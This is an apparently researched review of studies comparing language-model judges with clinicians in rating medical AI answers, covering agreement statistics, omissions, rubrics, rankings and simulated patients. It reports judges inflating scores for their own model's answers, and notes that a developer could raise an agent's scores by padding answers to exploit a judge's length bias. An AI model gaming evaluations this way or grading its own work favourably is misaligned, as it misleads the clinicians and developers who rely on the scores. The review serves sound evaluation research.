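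No judge or jury was equivalent to the clinicians on demographic bias. The judges gave nearly all of the roughly 3,000 answers a perfect score, while the local clinicians marked some of them down. A jury can't correct an error that all its members make. Unfamiliarity with Rwanda is probably not the whole explanation, because the judges did not fail in this way when rating understanding of the local context. The clinicians may also have been wrong sometimes. Williams and colleagues point out that without an independent definition of a correct answer, a study like this can't distinguish a judge's mistake from a clinician's. Even so, a clinic can't rely on these judges to detect the bias its own staff would see.

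The average kappa was 0.32 between two clinicians, 0.53 between two models and 0.22 between a model and a clinician. Repeated runs of the same model had an average kappa of 0.90. Agreement among model judges is therefore weak evidence that they agree with clinicians.

The researchers calculated the clinicians' kappa of 0.32 after the discussions, so it doesn't measure independent agreement. Their kappa beforehand was probably lower, so an ordinary clinician working alone may not agree with another clinician much more closely than these judges did. Kappa can be this low even though the discussions had brought every pair of scores to within one point. Two raters who gave only 4s and 5s at random, for example, would have a kappa of zero, although their scores would never differ by more than a point.

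Each answer cost $9.17 for a clinician to rate and about $0.12 for Claude, the most expensive model judge. For 3,000 answers, that is about $27,500 for one clinician's ratings and $360 for Claude's.

Williams and colleagues repeated the comparison in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's national language, using 108 of the questions. The average gap between MedGemma's scores and the clinicians' grew by 0.24 points, GPT-5's by 0.12 and Claude's by 0.05. Gemini's grew by about 0.10, but with a wide margin of error, and GPT-OSS's shrank by 0.13. The equal-weight jury's gap barely changed, apparently because some judges scored more harshly in Kinyarwanda and others more leniently. The judges also cost 4% to 11% more to run. The Kinyarwanda answers differed from the English ones, and some were machine translations, so the change of language may not explain all of these results.

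### Longer answers and familiar authors

The odds ratios for length in the table show that when an answer was one standard deviation longer, the odds of a higher score from clinicians rose by 20%. For the same answers, the odds rose by 157% with Claude and 238% with Gemini, despite the instruction to ignore length. Longer answers may really be better, but the clinicians favored them much less than the models did.

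Claude's average scores were closest to the clinicians', but it favored longer answers much more than they did. All else being equal, if one agent's answers are two standard deviations longer than another's, the odds of a higher score are multiplied by 6.6 (2.57²) when Claude is the judge and by only 1.44 when clinicians are. A developer who checked only Claude's average would miss this difference, and could raise an agent's scores by making its answers wordier.

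Part of the problem seems to be that model judges penalize irrelevant material too little. In the Rwandan study, every judge except GPT-5 was too lenient about it, but the judges were not generally too lenient about missing information. Pakull and colleagues found a similar imbalance in German summaries of medical reports. The judge they chose for their case study scored the summaries 1.31 points higher than experts did for conciseness and 0.48 points lower for thoroughness. In a long answer, a patient with chest pain may miss the advice on when to call an ambulance.

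Raters may also favour answers from their own group. In Rwanda, the clinicians showed this preference most strongly. Their odds of giving a higher score were 2.65 times as great for a clinician's answer as for a model's, whereas Gemini's were 1.66 times as great for answers from its own model family. The clinicians' preference could reflect a familiar style or answers that better suited Rwandan practice, and the ratio can't distinguish between these explanations.

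*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) compared how a model rated its own answers with how models from other families rated those same answers, so answer quality couldn't explain any difference in the ratings. Four of the five models rated their own answers more favourably.

Using a judge from another family may not be enough to remove this bias. In *Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications*, a study of replies to patients' messages, older judges from the GPT, Gemini and Llama families all preferred replies from a GPT-4 system to clinicians' drafts. Pakull and colleagues also found that all their judges favoured model-written discharge summaries. Some favoured the summaries more strongly than the model that had written them did, so Pakull and colleagues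 suspect a shared bias towards the style of model-written text more than self-recognition.

### What an answer leaves out

An omission can be harder for a patient to notice than a wrong statement, because there is nothing to check against other sources. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), DeLucia, Huang and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University tested whether model judges could find answers that omitted information a patient needs to make safe decisions. They used 540 answers from MedExpert about pregnancy and young adults' mental health, in which clinicians had listed the omissions and rated how harmful each was. They also used 1,281 conversations from HealthBench, each with one question from a member of the public and one answer.

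Three judges (Llama 3.3 70B, the medically trained OpenBioLLM-70B and GPT-5 Mini) used three rubrics:

- a three-point scale for whether the answer omitted anything important;
- a five-point scale that described levels of potential harm;
- a checklist of yes-or-no criteria for each question.

The area under the ROC curve ranged from 0.49 to 0.66 (0.5 is chance), excluding the checklist on HealthBench for reasons explained below. On MedExpert, no combination of judge and rubric exceeded 0.56. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to review 90% to 92% of all answers. They could expect to catch as many by reading a random 90%, so the judges would have saved them essentially no work.

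When a model judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they often did so for different reasons. For example, both gave a low completeness score to an answer about lifting weights during pregnancy, which any agreement statistic would count as agreement. But the clinician marked it down for not warning against weights that could fall on the abdomen. The judge's low score was for not saying when to stop exercising and seek help, such as when contractions are painful, and for not mentioning conditions that make lifting unsafe, such as pre-eclampsia (dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy).

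Suppose a developer uses the judge's explanation to improve the answer. The new version covers contractions and pre-eclampsia but still leaves out falling weights. The judge would now probably pass it, while the clinician could still call it incomplete for the original reason. The judge's points are sensible, and a clinician might be glad to add them, but they don't replace the clinician's own list.

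Across all shared verdicts of "incomplete", the judge named the clinician's main concern in only 24.6%. The reasons partly overlapped in another 45.2% and were entirely different in 30.2%. Extra concerns did not count against the judge, so this was a fairly generous test. However, GPT-5 Mini, one of the three judges, also decided whether the reasons matched, guided by a few examples from the researchers. The study also did not compare clinicians with each other, and two clinicians might not always name the same omission either.

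Between 50% and 81% of the model judges' false alarms, depending on the rubric, were about information that clinicians considered optional. When the judges passed incomplete answers, their explanations did not mention the clinician's concern in 49% to 77% of cases. A lower cut-off for flagging answers would have caught more incomplete answers but raised more false alarms.

The HealthBench half of this evidence has a serious weakness because its "clinician" verdicts are partly a model's. HealthBench had no ready-made completeness scores for these answers, so DeLucia and colleagues had GPT-4.1 assign them using the physicians' criteria. When the judges used the same criteria as a checklist, their area under the curve rose to between 0.85 and 0.93, but this mostly measures agreement between models applying one list, and the researchers rightly set it aside. An answer also had to meet 75% of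 the criteria to count as complete, a threshold that 77% of HealthBench's own "ideal" answers failed to reach. MedExpert avoids these problems because clinicians identified the omissions themselves, and the judges did even worse there.

This is consistent with the Rwandan finding that judges were not especially lenient about missing information, because Williams and colleagues compared average scores, which can match even when a judge gives its low scores to the wrong answers.

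An ophthalmology study also found completeness harder to judge than accuracy. Bulla, Lavinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, took 400 questions about eyes from YouTube comments and had four models answer them. A senior ophthalmologist and a trainee each rated 640 of the answers, as did a model jury. The kappas were as follows:

| Criterion | Jury and ophthalmologist | Jury and trainee | Ophthalmologist and trainee |
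|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Empathy | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Completeness | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

The jury agreed with each doctor more than the doctors agreed with each other on accuracy and empathy, but less on completeness. The doctors' raw agreement was 83.8% on accuracy and 79.5% on completeness. The kappa formula implies chance agreement of about 52% on both, so uneven labels do not explain the difference between these two criteria.

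To score accuracy, the jury compared each answer with a reference answer written by the senior ophthalmologist, who was also one of the raters it was tested against. This helped the jury agree with that rater, but its agreement with the trainee was nearly as high. The scoring criteria help explain the empathy result, because an answer could get the top score only by explicitly acknowledging the patient's feelings, which any rater can see in the text.

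### Better prompts and newer judges

These studies arguably tested model judges under poor conditions. Williams and colleagues used one simple prompt and did not refine it. They suggest that Rwandan guidelines, information about local diseases and worked examples might narrow the gap. DeLucia and colleagues used two older open models and a small commercial one. Developers have since released stronger models than any of these judges.

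A study described by Genovese and colleagues gives some support to the point about prompts. In it, a GPT-4o judge scored medical answers on scales from 0 to 3. Its average error fell from 1.20 to 0.94 when the researchers added examples from experts, and to 0.62 when they added scoring guidelines. They apparently refined the prompt on the same 94 cases they used to measure the error, so the improvement on new cases could be smaller.

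Pakull and colleagues tested the idea more widely, with six open judges and three formats: scores on a scale, choices between two texts and searches for errors. No prompt change improved any judge's performance in all three formats. Detailed rules made scale scores worse for every judge. Examples usually helped with scales and comparisons, but in the search for errors they raised one judge's recall by 17 percentage points and lowered another's by 15. Pakull and colleagues think that examples refine how a judge already interprets a word like "thorough", while rules replace that interpretation with a definition that the judge applies less well.

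Examples gave mixed results for omissions too. On HealthBench, examples raised Llama's recall with the three-point scale from 4% to 47%, mostly because Llama flagged far more answers. Llama's area under the curve rose from 0.53 to 0.63, but GPT-5 Mini's fell from 0.64 to 0.58. On MedExpert, examples did not raise any judge's area under the curve above 0.56.

The evidence on newer judges is encouraging for factual questions. Philipp and colleagues had ten physicians and nine models use a reference answer to mark short German answers as right or wrong. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.694 with the physicians' consensus, compared with 0.709 between a physician and the rest of the panel. But raters could also abstain, and the physicians did so more often on questions they found difficult. Seven of the nine models abstained on at most 0.51% of answers, so their abstentions gave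 almost no indication of which verdicts a physician should check.

However, a stronger model is not always a better judge. In *ClinConsensus*, which had models check Chinese answers against physicians' yes-or-no criteria, GPT-5.1 had a macro-F1 of 0.759. A much smaller open model, Qwen3-8B, scored 0.777, and a judge the researchers trained for the task scored 0.826.

The reply therefore explains some of the gap, and perhaps a good deal of it on factual criteria. But it is untested on the criteria that matter most, because the newer results don't cover demographic bias in Rwanda or whether judges find the omissions a clinician would find. Williams and colleagues have published their questions, answers and ratings, so researchers could test the reply by having a current judge score the whole set, which would cost a few hundred dollars at the prices Williams and colleagues paid.

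### Why specific yes-or-no criteria help

Rubric design may matter as much as the choice of judge. In OpenAI's check of HealthBench's grader, the grader matched physicians on all 34 criteria tested, while the best judge in the Rwandan study did so on 4 of 11. HealthBench used yes-or-no criteria, mostly written for a particular case, and the Rwandan study used general five-point scales. The questions, answers and judges also differed, so this comparison alone does not prove that the rubrics caused the difference in agreement.

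There is good reason to expect clinicians and model judges to disagree less on specific criteria than on general scales. To rate missing information on a general scale, each rater must decide what a reply to a woman with chest pain should contain, check whether it does, weigh whatever is missing and convert the result into a number. A careful clinician and a careful model judge can differ at every step. With a HealthBench-style criterion such as "asks about medicines started recently", they only have to check whether the reply meets it.

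In *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1's scores had a correlation of 0.54 with physicians' scores when it used yes-or-no criteria for each case, and 0.26 when it gave one overall score for quality. The comparison favours the criteria, because the physicians had used them too. It also covers only 50 cases and two physicians. With so few cases, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 0.31 to 0.71 for the criteria and from −0.02 to 0.50 for the overall score, so the true difference could be small.

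Evidence from outside medicine is consistent with this. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) tested AI systems that write research reports and found that replacing three possible grades with two raised agreement between model judges and people from about 0.55 to 0.73 (macro-F1). Some of that gain is automatic, because matching by luck is easier with fewer options. If all the grades were equally common, random grading would score 0.33 with three grades and 0.50 with two. Rescaling the results so that chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1 gives 0.32 and 0.46, a smaller improvement.

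The 2026 review *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* warns about this and calls for agreement figures that correct for chance. It also describes CheckEval, a non-medical study in which yes-or-no questions raised the average agreement among twelve judges by 0.45. That increase is in agreement between models, which can be high even when agreement with clinicians is low, as the Rwandan results show.

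Criteria do not always have to be specific to one case. The judge in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* agreed closely with physicians using four categories that applied to every answer about surgery, although it also used approved patient information, which served much the same purpose as a list of what each answer should say.

Specific criteria do not remove all disagreement. According to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, physicians gave different verdicts in 22.5% of cases when deciding only whether an answer met a criterion. They mostly agreed on clearly good and clearly bad answers and disagreed on those in between.

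### Who has to write the criteria

A yes-or-no rubric moves the work of deciding what an answer should contain, which may be the hard part of judging, from the rater to the rubric's author. On MedExpert, DeLucia and colleagues had each model judge write its own checklist for a question, using two similar HealthBench questions as examples. The area under the curve was 0.50 or 0.51 for all three judges, no better than chance. About 81% of the false alarms with checklists concerned information that the judges treated as important but clinicians considered optional.

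In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) got better results from model-written criteria, though for a different task. Their company, Canvas Medical, sells a system that turns recordings of consultations into medical notes. For each of 823 cases, two clinicians and a model independently wrote criteria for a good note. A model then scored notes from seven versions of the system against all three sets.

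The researchers used Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, to measure how similarly two sets of criteria ranked the same notes. Tau is 1 when the rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. For the first four versions, tau was 0.47–0.57 between two clinicians' criteria and 0.34–0.44 between a clinician's and the model's. For the last three, it was 0.38–0.43 between two clinicians' criteria and 0.42–0.46 between a clinician's and the model's.

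Shah and colleagues attribute the change partly to better model-written criteria. But the model seems to have written its criteria only once per case, so the change must have come from the notes. By the later versions, the median score had risen from about 84% to 95%, which left fewer obvious differences to rank. This explains why the clinicians' criteria agreed less with each other, but not why the model's criteria agreed slightly more with the clinicians'. Applying the result to medical advice would be risky in any case, because a transcript already contains most of what a good note should include, whereas someone writing a rubric for advice has to know what the patient needs to hear.

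Clinicians took about 18 minutes to write each set of criteria, at a cost of about $29.50, while a set written by the model cost about $0.02. The researchers could use a clinician's set only if the model scorer, using it, consistently scored the clinician's favourite note above the one they liked least. Only 3,060 of 5,797 sets passed. Clinicians found treatment plans and patients' emotions among the hardest things to turn into criteria.

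A compromise is for clinicians to supply the medical content and a model to turn it into criteria. Yan and colleagues started with advice that verified physicians had given patients online, and a small model rewrote it as yes-or-no criteria. Two physicians accepted 96% and 91% of a sample as accurate and relevant. This check can identify bad criteria but not missing ones, so someone still has to read the whole list for omissions. That person should know the local conditions, because a list from physicians elsewhere might not cover the bias that the Rwandan clinicians noticed, and nothing would then prompt the judge to check for it.

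Writing criteria for a model judge saves money only if researchers reuse them enough. The criteria for a question cost $29.50 and each model judgment costs $0.12, while a clinician costs $9.17 per answer, so the model judge becomes cheaper at the fourth answer to the same question. These prices come from different countries and tasks, so the comparison is rough. Researchers who rerun a fixed set of test cases with every new model will reach four answers quickly. A live conversation with a patient happens only once, so writing criteria for it could cost more than having a clinician read it.

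### From single answers to conversations

Most of these results concern a single answer to a single question, but whether an answer is safe can depend on what the user said earlier. In an example from Williams and colleagues, a user mentions recently losing their job and later asks for nearby tall bridges, which the chatbot lists. The list looks harmless on its own, but the earlier remark makes it look dangerous because the user may be thinking of suicide. A judge of the whole conversation has to connect that remark with the request.

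Completeness also means something different in a conversation. If the woman with chest pain writes two sentences, a good first reply might be a short question about breathlessness or new medicines, which would omit nearly everything expected of a single answer. A judge biased towards long answers could give a higher score to an agent that lists ten causes of chest pain without finding out more about her. Scoring each reply separately and averaging the results would therefore penalise the questions that a consultation requires.

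Specific criteria are also harder to write for a dialogue, because what the agent should say next depends on what the patient has told it. For example, "Tells her to take the capsules sitting up with plenty of water" is a fair criterion only after the doxycycline has come up. Whoever writes the criterion can make it conditional or apply it to the whole conversation, but can't foresee every route the conversation might take.

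Judges will not necessarily do worse on conversations than on single answers. They agreed well with clinicians about whether an agent gave in to a patient's demands over ten exchanges, and a longer transcript sometimes makes a failure easier to see. But a kappa from single answers is a poor basis for trusting a judge with whole consultations. For criteria such as completeness, researchers should have clinicians and the judge read the same full transcripts and list what is missing, then compare the lists as well as the verdicts.

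## Whether a model judge picks the same winner as clinicians

A clinic buying an agent mostly wants to know which candidate is best, and a developer wants to know whether the new version beats the old one. A model judge is good enough for both purposes if it ranks the systems as clinicians would. Its agreement with clinicians on individual cases is a poor predictor of whether the rankings will match.

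Suppose clinicians compare agents A and B on 100 cases and prefer A in 53. A model judge agrees with them in 90 cases but reverses seven of A's wins and three of B's, so it picks B by 51 to 49. Now suppose the clinicians had preferred A in 80 cases. A judge that reversed 24 of A's wins and six of B's would agree with them in only 70 cases but would still pick A, by 62 to 38. In these examples, the number of errors matters less than whether they favour one agent and how far apart the agents are.

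### Four systems and 149 physicians

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared physicians' rankings with those of model judges. Its dataset, Real-POCQi, consists of 620 questions that US physicians put to OpenEvidence, a commercial AI tool for clinicians, during one week in June 2026. One physician asked how soon after a birth to repeat a blood sugar test in a woman with prediabetes.

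OpenEvidence and three general models answered the questions. Then 149 practising physicians from 36 states compared pairs of answers to questions in their own specialty, without knowing which system had written which. For each of five qualities, they chose the better answer or called the two about equal. A system's win difference is the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. These are the results from physicians who saw the answers without citations:

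| Quality | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24.7 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −21.1 |
| Clinical utility | 29.6 | 3.5 | −13.7 | −19.4 |
| Source quality | 38.8 | −2.7 | −14.1 | −22.1 |
| Verifiability | 26.2 | 0.5 | −8.6 | −18.0 |
| Completeness | 30.9 | 3.1 | −3.8 | −30.2 |

The three general models then judged the same pairs. They generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best, but not on the order of the rest. Feng and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, averaged over the five qualities. Four systems form six pairs, so there are 30 pairs to put in order across the five qualities, and each average tau corresponds to a number of pairs in the physicians' order:

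| Judge | Average tau | Pairs in the physicians' order, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 19 |
| Jury of all three | −0.067 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 12 |

Random guessing would get about 15 pairs right. A judge that ranked OpenEvidence first on every quality would also get 15 right, even if it got every other pair wrong. The jury and GPT-5.5 scored below 15, so each must have ranked another system first on at least one quality.

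Some of the disagreement is harmless. The physicians rated Claude and Gemini almost equally accurate, so it matters little if a judge reverses them on accuracy. But reversing these two models doesn't explain all of the disagreement. A judge that reversed them on all five qualities and agreed with the physicians on every other pair would still match the physicians on 25 pairs, and every judge matched fewer.

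The physicians agreed only modestly with each other. When two of them rated the same pair of answers, their ratings were within one point on the five-point scale 74% to 77% of the time, compared with 52% for random ratings. Their weighted kappa was between 0.23 and 0.38 on four of the qualities and 0.09 on verifiability. Haste may have contributed to the disagreement, since the median comparison took about two minutes.

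Pooled rankings are steadier than individual verdicts. Feng and colleagues published separate results for physicians with and without OpenEvidence accounts, and the two groups agreed on the order of the systems in 25 of the 30 pairs, a tau of 0.67. By that rough standard, Gemini was a somewhat worse judge than a second group of physicians would have been, and GPT-5.5 and the jury were far worse.

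The judges also reported larger win differences than the physicians did, so a developer relying on them would overestimate how far ahead the leading system was. This may be partly because the researchers instructed the judges to call a tie only when two answers were "genuinely indistinguishable". Physicians comparing Gemini with Claude on accuracy called a tie 45% of the time. The researchers set the judges to do minimal reasoning and did not tune them, so current models could do better than these results.

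### The winner's part in the study

OpenEvidence supplied the questions, helped plan the data collection, emailed the surveys and paid the physicians who responded. The researchers are not affiliated with the company. They specified the analysis in advance and ran it without knowing which system was which.

OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, but only 149 completed the evaluation, and those who responded may already have thought well of it. Physicians with OpenEvidence accounts favoured its answers more, with a win difference of 33.8 for accuracy compared with 22.6 among those without accounts, but those without accounts still ranked it first on every quality. On 187 HealthBench questions, which OpenEvidence did not supply, it still led in accuracy, but by only 14.1. The model judges, which this self-selection could not affect, also generally ranked it first, which is some evidence that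 its lead was real.

### Judges that rate their own answers

The physicians ranked GPT-5.5 last on all five qualities, but as a judge it rated its own answers much more highly, especially for accuracy and clinical utility. A general preference for long answers cannot explain these higher ratings, because GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons.

However, length may explain part of the physicians' verdict. GPT-5.5's win difference for accuracy was −23.2 when its answer was the shorter one and 2.1 when it was the longer one. As a judge, GPT-5.5 may have favored a brief style that the physicians marked down, in which case its preference for its own answers would partly be a preference for brevity.

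The jury did worse than two of its three members, probably because the ratings from GPT-5.5, which was also a contestant, pulled the combined verdict towards its own answers. Each member has a lot of influence in a jury of only three.

A much smaller bias could change the order of models whose scores are closer. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, had eight models write second opinions on 190 published hospital cases. One of the eight, GPT-OSS-120B, was also the judge, after the researchers had adjusted its instructions to bring its scores closer to physicians' ratings of other cases. By its own scores, it came second in both formats tested. In the free-form reports, it averaged 2.543 on a scale from 0 to 3, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro came third with 2.514.

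GPT-OSS-120B gave its own management plans in those reports full marks every time, although the average across the eight models was 2.44. If it had given itself an average of 2.7, it would have fallen to third place. Physicians did not rate these reports, so there is no way to check whether its plans deserved full marks.

Self-preference does not always appear. In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, a model judge only had to decide whether a diagnosis was right, and a physician agreed with it on 96.5% of 200 cases. The judge showed no tendency to favour either source for the 37 patients with both an AI diagnosis and a human one, though a small bias could go undetected in so few pairs. A jury in a South African study showed no self-preference either, and in Rwanda clinicians favoured their own kind more strongly than any model judge did.

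### Two panels of physicians, two winners

Another study of real clinical questions produced the opposite ranking. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes a comparison that Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone published in *Nature Medicine* on June 12, 2026. General models did better than two specialised tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI.

Part of the study used existing benchmarks, with 500 exam-style questions and 500 tasks testing alignment with physicians' judgement, according to The Jerusalem Post's *A surprise in the AI world*. Gemini got 97.4% of the exam questions right and the specialised tools about 89%. A panel of three models assessed the benchmark answers, and the study's peer reviewers objected that general models may have seen the benchmarks' answers in training. The researchers then added 100 real questions and had three blinded physicians rate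 each answer, and the general models won again.

The two studies collected their physicians' ratings differently:

| | Feng and colleagues | Oermann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of real questions | OpenEvidence | An enterprise version of ChatGPT |
| Real questions | 620 | 100 |
| Physicians | 149, from 36 states | 12, from one institution |
| Matched to specialty | Yes | Not known |
| Shown to the physician | Two answers side by side | One answer at a time |
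| Rating | Which answer is better, and by how much | Four-point scale with a rubric |
| General models | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Winner | OpenEvidence | General models |

Rating one answer at a time can hide a difference when both answers get the top score. Comparing two answers makes the physician look for a difference, but it also makes length and layout more noticeable. Feng and colleagues argue that side-by-side comparison by specialists is more accurate. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher whom Spichak interviewed, expected physicians' overall impressions to favour general models because those models write more fluently. But if fluency were the deciding factor, it should have helped the general models in both studies.

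The source of the questions may matter more than the format. In each study, the winner was the kind of tool physicians had originally chosen for the question. Physicians may look up a drug dose in OpenEvidence and take a puzzling case to ChatGPT, and each tool may be better at what people use it for. This cannot fully explain the results, because OpenEvidence also won on HealthBench questions when Feng and colleagues' physicians rated the answers.

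Using models as raters does not explain the reversal either. In the NYU study, both the physicians and the model panel favoured the general models, while the model judges in Real-POCQi generally favoured OpenEvidence. The two studies also tested different general models, except for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was in both.

OpenEvidence accused the NYU researchers of an undisclosed conflict of interest. The company said they had asked for access to its system to power their own medical AI, and that it had refused. Oermann told Spichak that the researchers stood by the study and had disclosed their relevant interests as the journal and institution required.

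The two panels of physicians picked different winners, so a model judge cannot agree with both. A clinic choosing between these products would learn most from a panel that resembles its own staff and rates answers to the questions its staff ask.

### When the order of the texts changes the verdict

Both studies compared AI systems with each other. Pakull and colleagues also compared AI writing with human writing, using four clinicians and six open-weight judges (models that a hospital can run on its own computers) to assess pairs of German discharge summaries. The researchers did not test commercial models because European data protection law makes it hard for hospitals to send records to outside companies.

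The judges compared each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. Reversing the order changed between 17% and 34% of the verdicts, depending on the judge. MedGemma, the only medically trained model of the six, was the least stable. It picked the same summary as most of the clinicians 54% of the time when the human-written summary came first and 30% when it came second.

If one agent's text always comes first, order bias can determine which agent wins. Feng and colleagues randomised the order, which stops the bias from favouring one agent overall but leaves individual verdicts unreliable. Suppose a judge picks whichever text comes first in a third of its verdicts, and prefers agent A 60% of the time in the rest. With random order, A's overall share of wins falls to about 57%, and it takes more cases to show that A is better. Showing every pair in both orders and counting a flipped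 verdict as a tie is safer, but requires twice as many judgements.

Pakull and colleagues then examined whether replacing the clinicians with a model judge would change the winner. For the discharge summaries, they used gpt-oss-120b with worked examples, which had matched the experts relatively well. The winner changed in 41.7% of comparisons (95% confidence interval 26.9% to 58.4%). The share was lowest (22.9%) when the question was which summary a human had written, and highest (54.3%) when the question was which summary was more clinically useful.

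Even so, the judge and the clinicians picked the same overall winner. The clinicians preferred the human-written summary in 84.6% of comparisons and the model-written one in 7.4%, and called the rest ties. The judge preferred the human-written one in 66.3% and the model-written one in 33.7%, and never called a tie. The human summaries led by more than eleven to one with the clinicians but only about two to one with the judge. A shift of this size would have reversed the result if the clinicians had preferred the human summaries only slightly. The bias towards model-written text may matter less when both candidates are models, since it can help both, but it makes model judges a poor choice for deciding whether an agent writes better than a doctor.

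Pakull and colleagues ran the same test on other documents. When gpt-oss-120b scored summaries of reports and nursing notes on a scale, 57.2% of its scores differed from the experts' consensus. In letters to cancer patients, the judge best at finding errors missed 10.2% of those that experts considered major or critical (confidence interval 5% to 18%). The judges were chosen and tested on the same texts, so they could do worse on new ones.

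Model judges agreed with the experts less when picking winners than when giving scores. Averaged across criteria, Gwet's coefficient was at least 0.62 for every judge on the two scoring tasks but at most 0.50 on the comparisons. The scoring tasks also used different texts and gave credit for near misses, which could also explain some of the gap. Still, a developer who has checked only a judge's scores doesn't know how well it picks winners.

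All of these experts worked at a single hospital, so some of the disagreement could reflect local habits. A multicentre study by Shi and colleagues, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in July 2026, suggests that local habits are less likely to explain such disagreement in general. Bokov and colleagues report that more than 400 physicians in the study rated AI output on real, anonymised cases, and that their ratings differed substantially from those of matched AI evaluators. A few unusual raters could hardly account for a difference across so many physicians. Different ratings can still produce the same ranking, however, so this result alone does not show that the AI evaluators would have chosen a different winner.

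### What carries over to conversations

None of these studies had judges choose between two consultations. Feng and colleagues excluded questions that physicians had asked partway through a conversation, Pakull and colleagues used documents, and Shi and colleagues had physicians rate output on written cases. The rankings should not be applied to agents that talk to patients, because an answer that a cardiologist finds complete and well sourced could be useless to a frightened patient with chest pain.

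The biases are more likely to carry over to consultations. A transcript contains a lot of the agent's own writing, so a judge from the same model family has many chances to favour it. Transcripts are also much longer than single answers, and there is no obvious reason to expect a judge that is sensitive to the order of two discharge summaries to be less sensitive to the order of two consultations.

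Comparing conversations is harder than comparing answers to a single question, because two agents interviewing the same patient soon have different facts to work from. If agent A asks about new medicines and learns that the patient is taking doxycycline, while agent B never asks, B's advice about acid reflux may still look sensible beside A's. To pick the right winner, the judge has to notice the question B didn't ask, and model judges have been poor at finding what clinicians consider missing.

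As in the example of agents A and B, the size of the gap between agents matters. In SycoEval-EM, some agents never gave in to a patient's demands and one always did, and the jury almost always agreed with physicians about which had given in. A judge that accurate would put those agents in the right order. But if two agents differ by only a few points in how well they calm the woman with chest pain, a judge's bias toward one agent's style could easily decide the winner.

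## Simulated patients compared with people

Neither clinicians nor model judges can correct for a simulated patient that answers too clearly, so researchers have compared simulated patients with people. Some have asked clinicians whether each reply fits the case record and sounds plausible. Others have tested whether people can tell simulated conversations from human ones, or whether a group of simulated patients varies as much as a group of people. Each of these tests is stricter than the one before, and passing one does not guarantee passing the next.

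### True to the record and plausible to a clinician

*GPAGENTBENCH-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agents on cases from real visits to general practitioners. GPT-4o-mini played the patients, each with an assigned personality, command of the language, memory and degree of confusion. Two senior physicians compared 32 of the conversations, two for each agent, with the original records. They judged 96.9% of the patients' turns consistent with the record and 93.8% realistic, and judged that the patient kept to its assigned traits in 87.5% of the conversations. The physicians agreed closely, with kappas from 0.81 to 0.98.

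These results are good, but the test was lenient. The physicians only had to decide whether a real patient could plausibly have said each turn, and most single sentences pass that easily. AgentClinic's raters, who scored whole dialogues out of ten, gave the patients an average of 6.7 for realism. If 6.2% of turns are unrealistic and they occur at random, about 27% of conversations with five patient turns will contain at least one. A simulated patient can also seem unrealistic even if every turn is plausible. For example, a real person with chest pain might answer one question in a neat sentence, but few would answer ten in a row that way.

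The 87.5% may also overstate how well the difficult patients were simulated. Each agent talked to one ordinary patient and one who was forgetful or confused, and there were four failures among the 32 conversations. If all four involved the 16 difficult patients, a quarter of those patients were not difficult in the way the researchers intended.

In *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Health Care AI*, Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues (2026) checked individual facts instead of turns. They built simulated patients from US health records and had them talk to a chatbot that recommends antidepressants. Of the 8,210 medical facts the simulated patients mentioned, a model judge, Claude Opus 4.6, labelled 96.6% as accurate, 1.1% as distorted and 2.3% as missing from the patient's profile.

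To check that the judge was not approving everything, the researchers replaced 292 facts with similar but wrong ones, such as prehypertension for hypertension or mild depression for moderate, and mixed them with about 1,500 unaltered facts. The judge's kappa with human annotators was 0.78 on the whole set but only 0.24 on the altered facts. The two annotators, a nurse and a psychology graduate, agreed with each other only slightly better on the altered facts (kappa 0.30).

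The low kappas exaggerate the problem, because "inaccurate" was the right label for all the altered facts, and kappa can be low despite high agreement when one label dominates. The study's other agreement figures imply that the judge and the annotators gave the same label to nearly four fifths of the altered facts, and that raters accepted roughly a fifth of them as accurate. If the judge missed real distortions at the same rate, there were about 110 out of 8,210 rather than the 88 it reported, so these patients were probably faithful to their profiles. But a rater who confuses mild with moderate depression one time in five is unreliable for checking any single conversation.

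### Whether people can tell the difference

A simulated patient's reply can match the patient record and still sound like a machine. *The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence* (Matos, Buege and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant comparison because it uses 2,053 conversations between real patients and a chatbot. Most of the researchers work at Verily Health, a company with its own health chatbot.

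Real users varied widely in how they communicated and expressed emotion, but developers often test chatbots on simulated patients who are cooperative and articulate. Matos and colleagues point out that a real patient may leave out an embarrassing symptom unless the chatbot asks about it sensitively. A scripted patient who answers every question will report the symptom however the chatbot asks, so the test does not penalize tactlessness.

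The researchers then built a simulator that sets the medical facts, the patient's emotional state, the conversational strategy and the writing style separately, so the same chest pain can come from a calm patient or a frightened one. Fifteen people tried to tell the simulated conversations from real ones and were right 55% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time if half the conversations were real.

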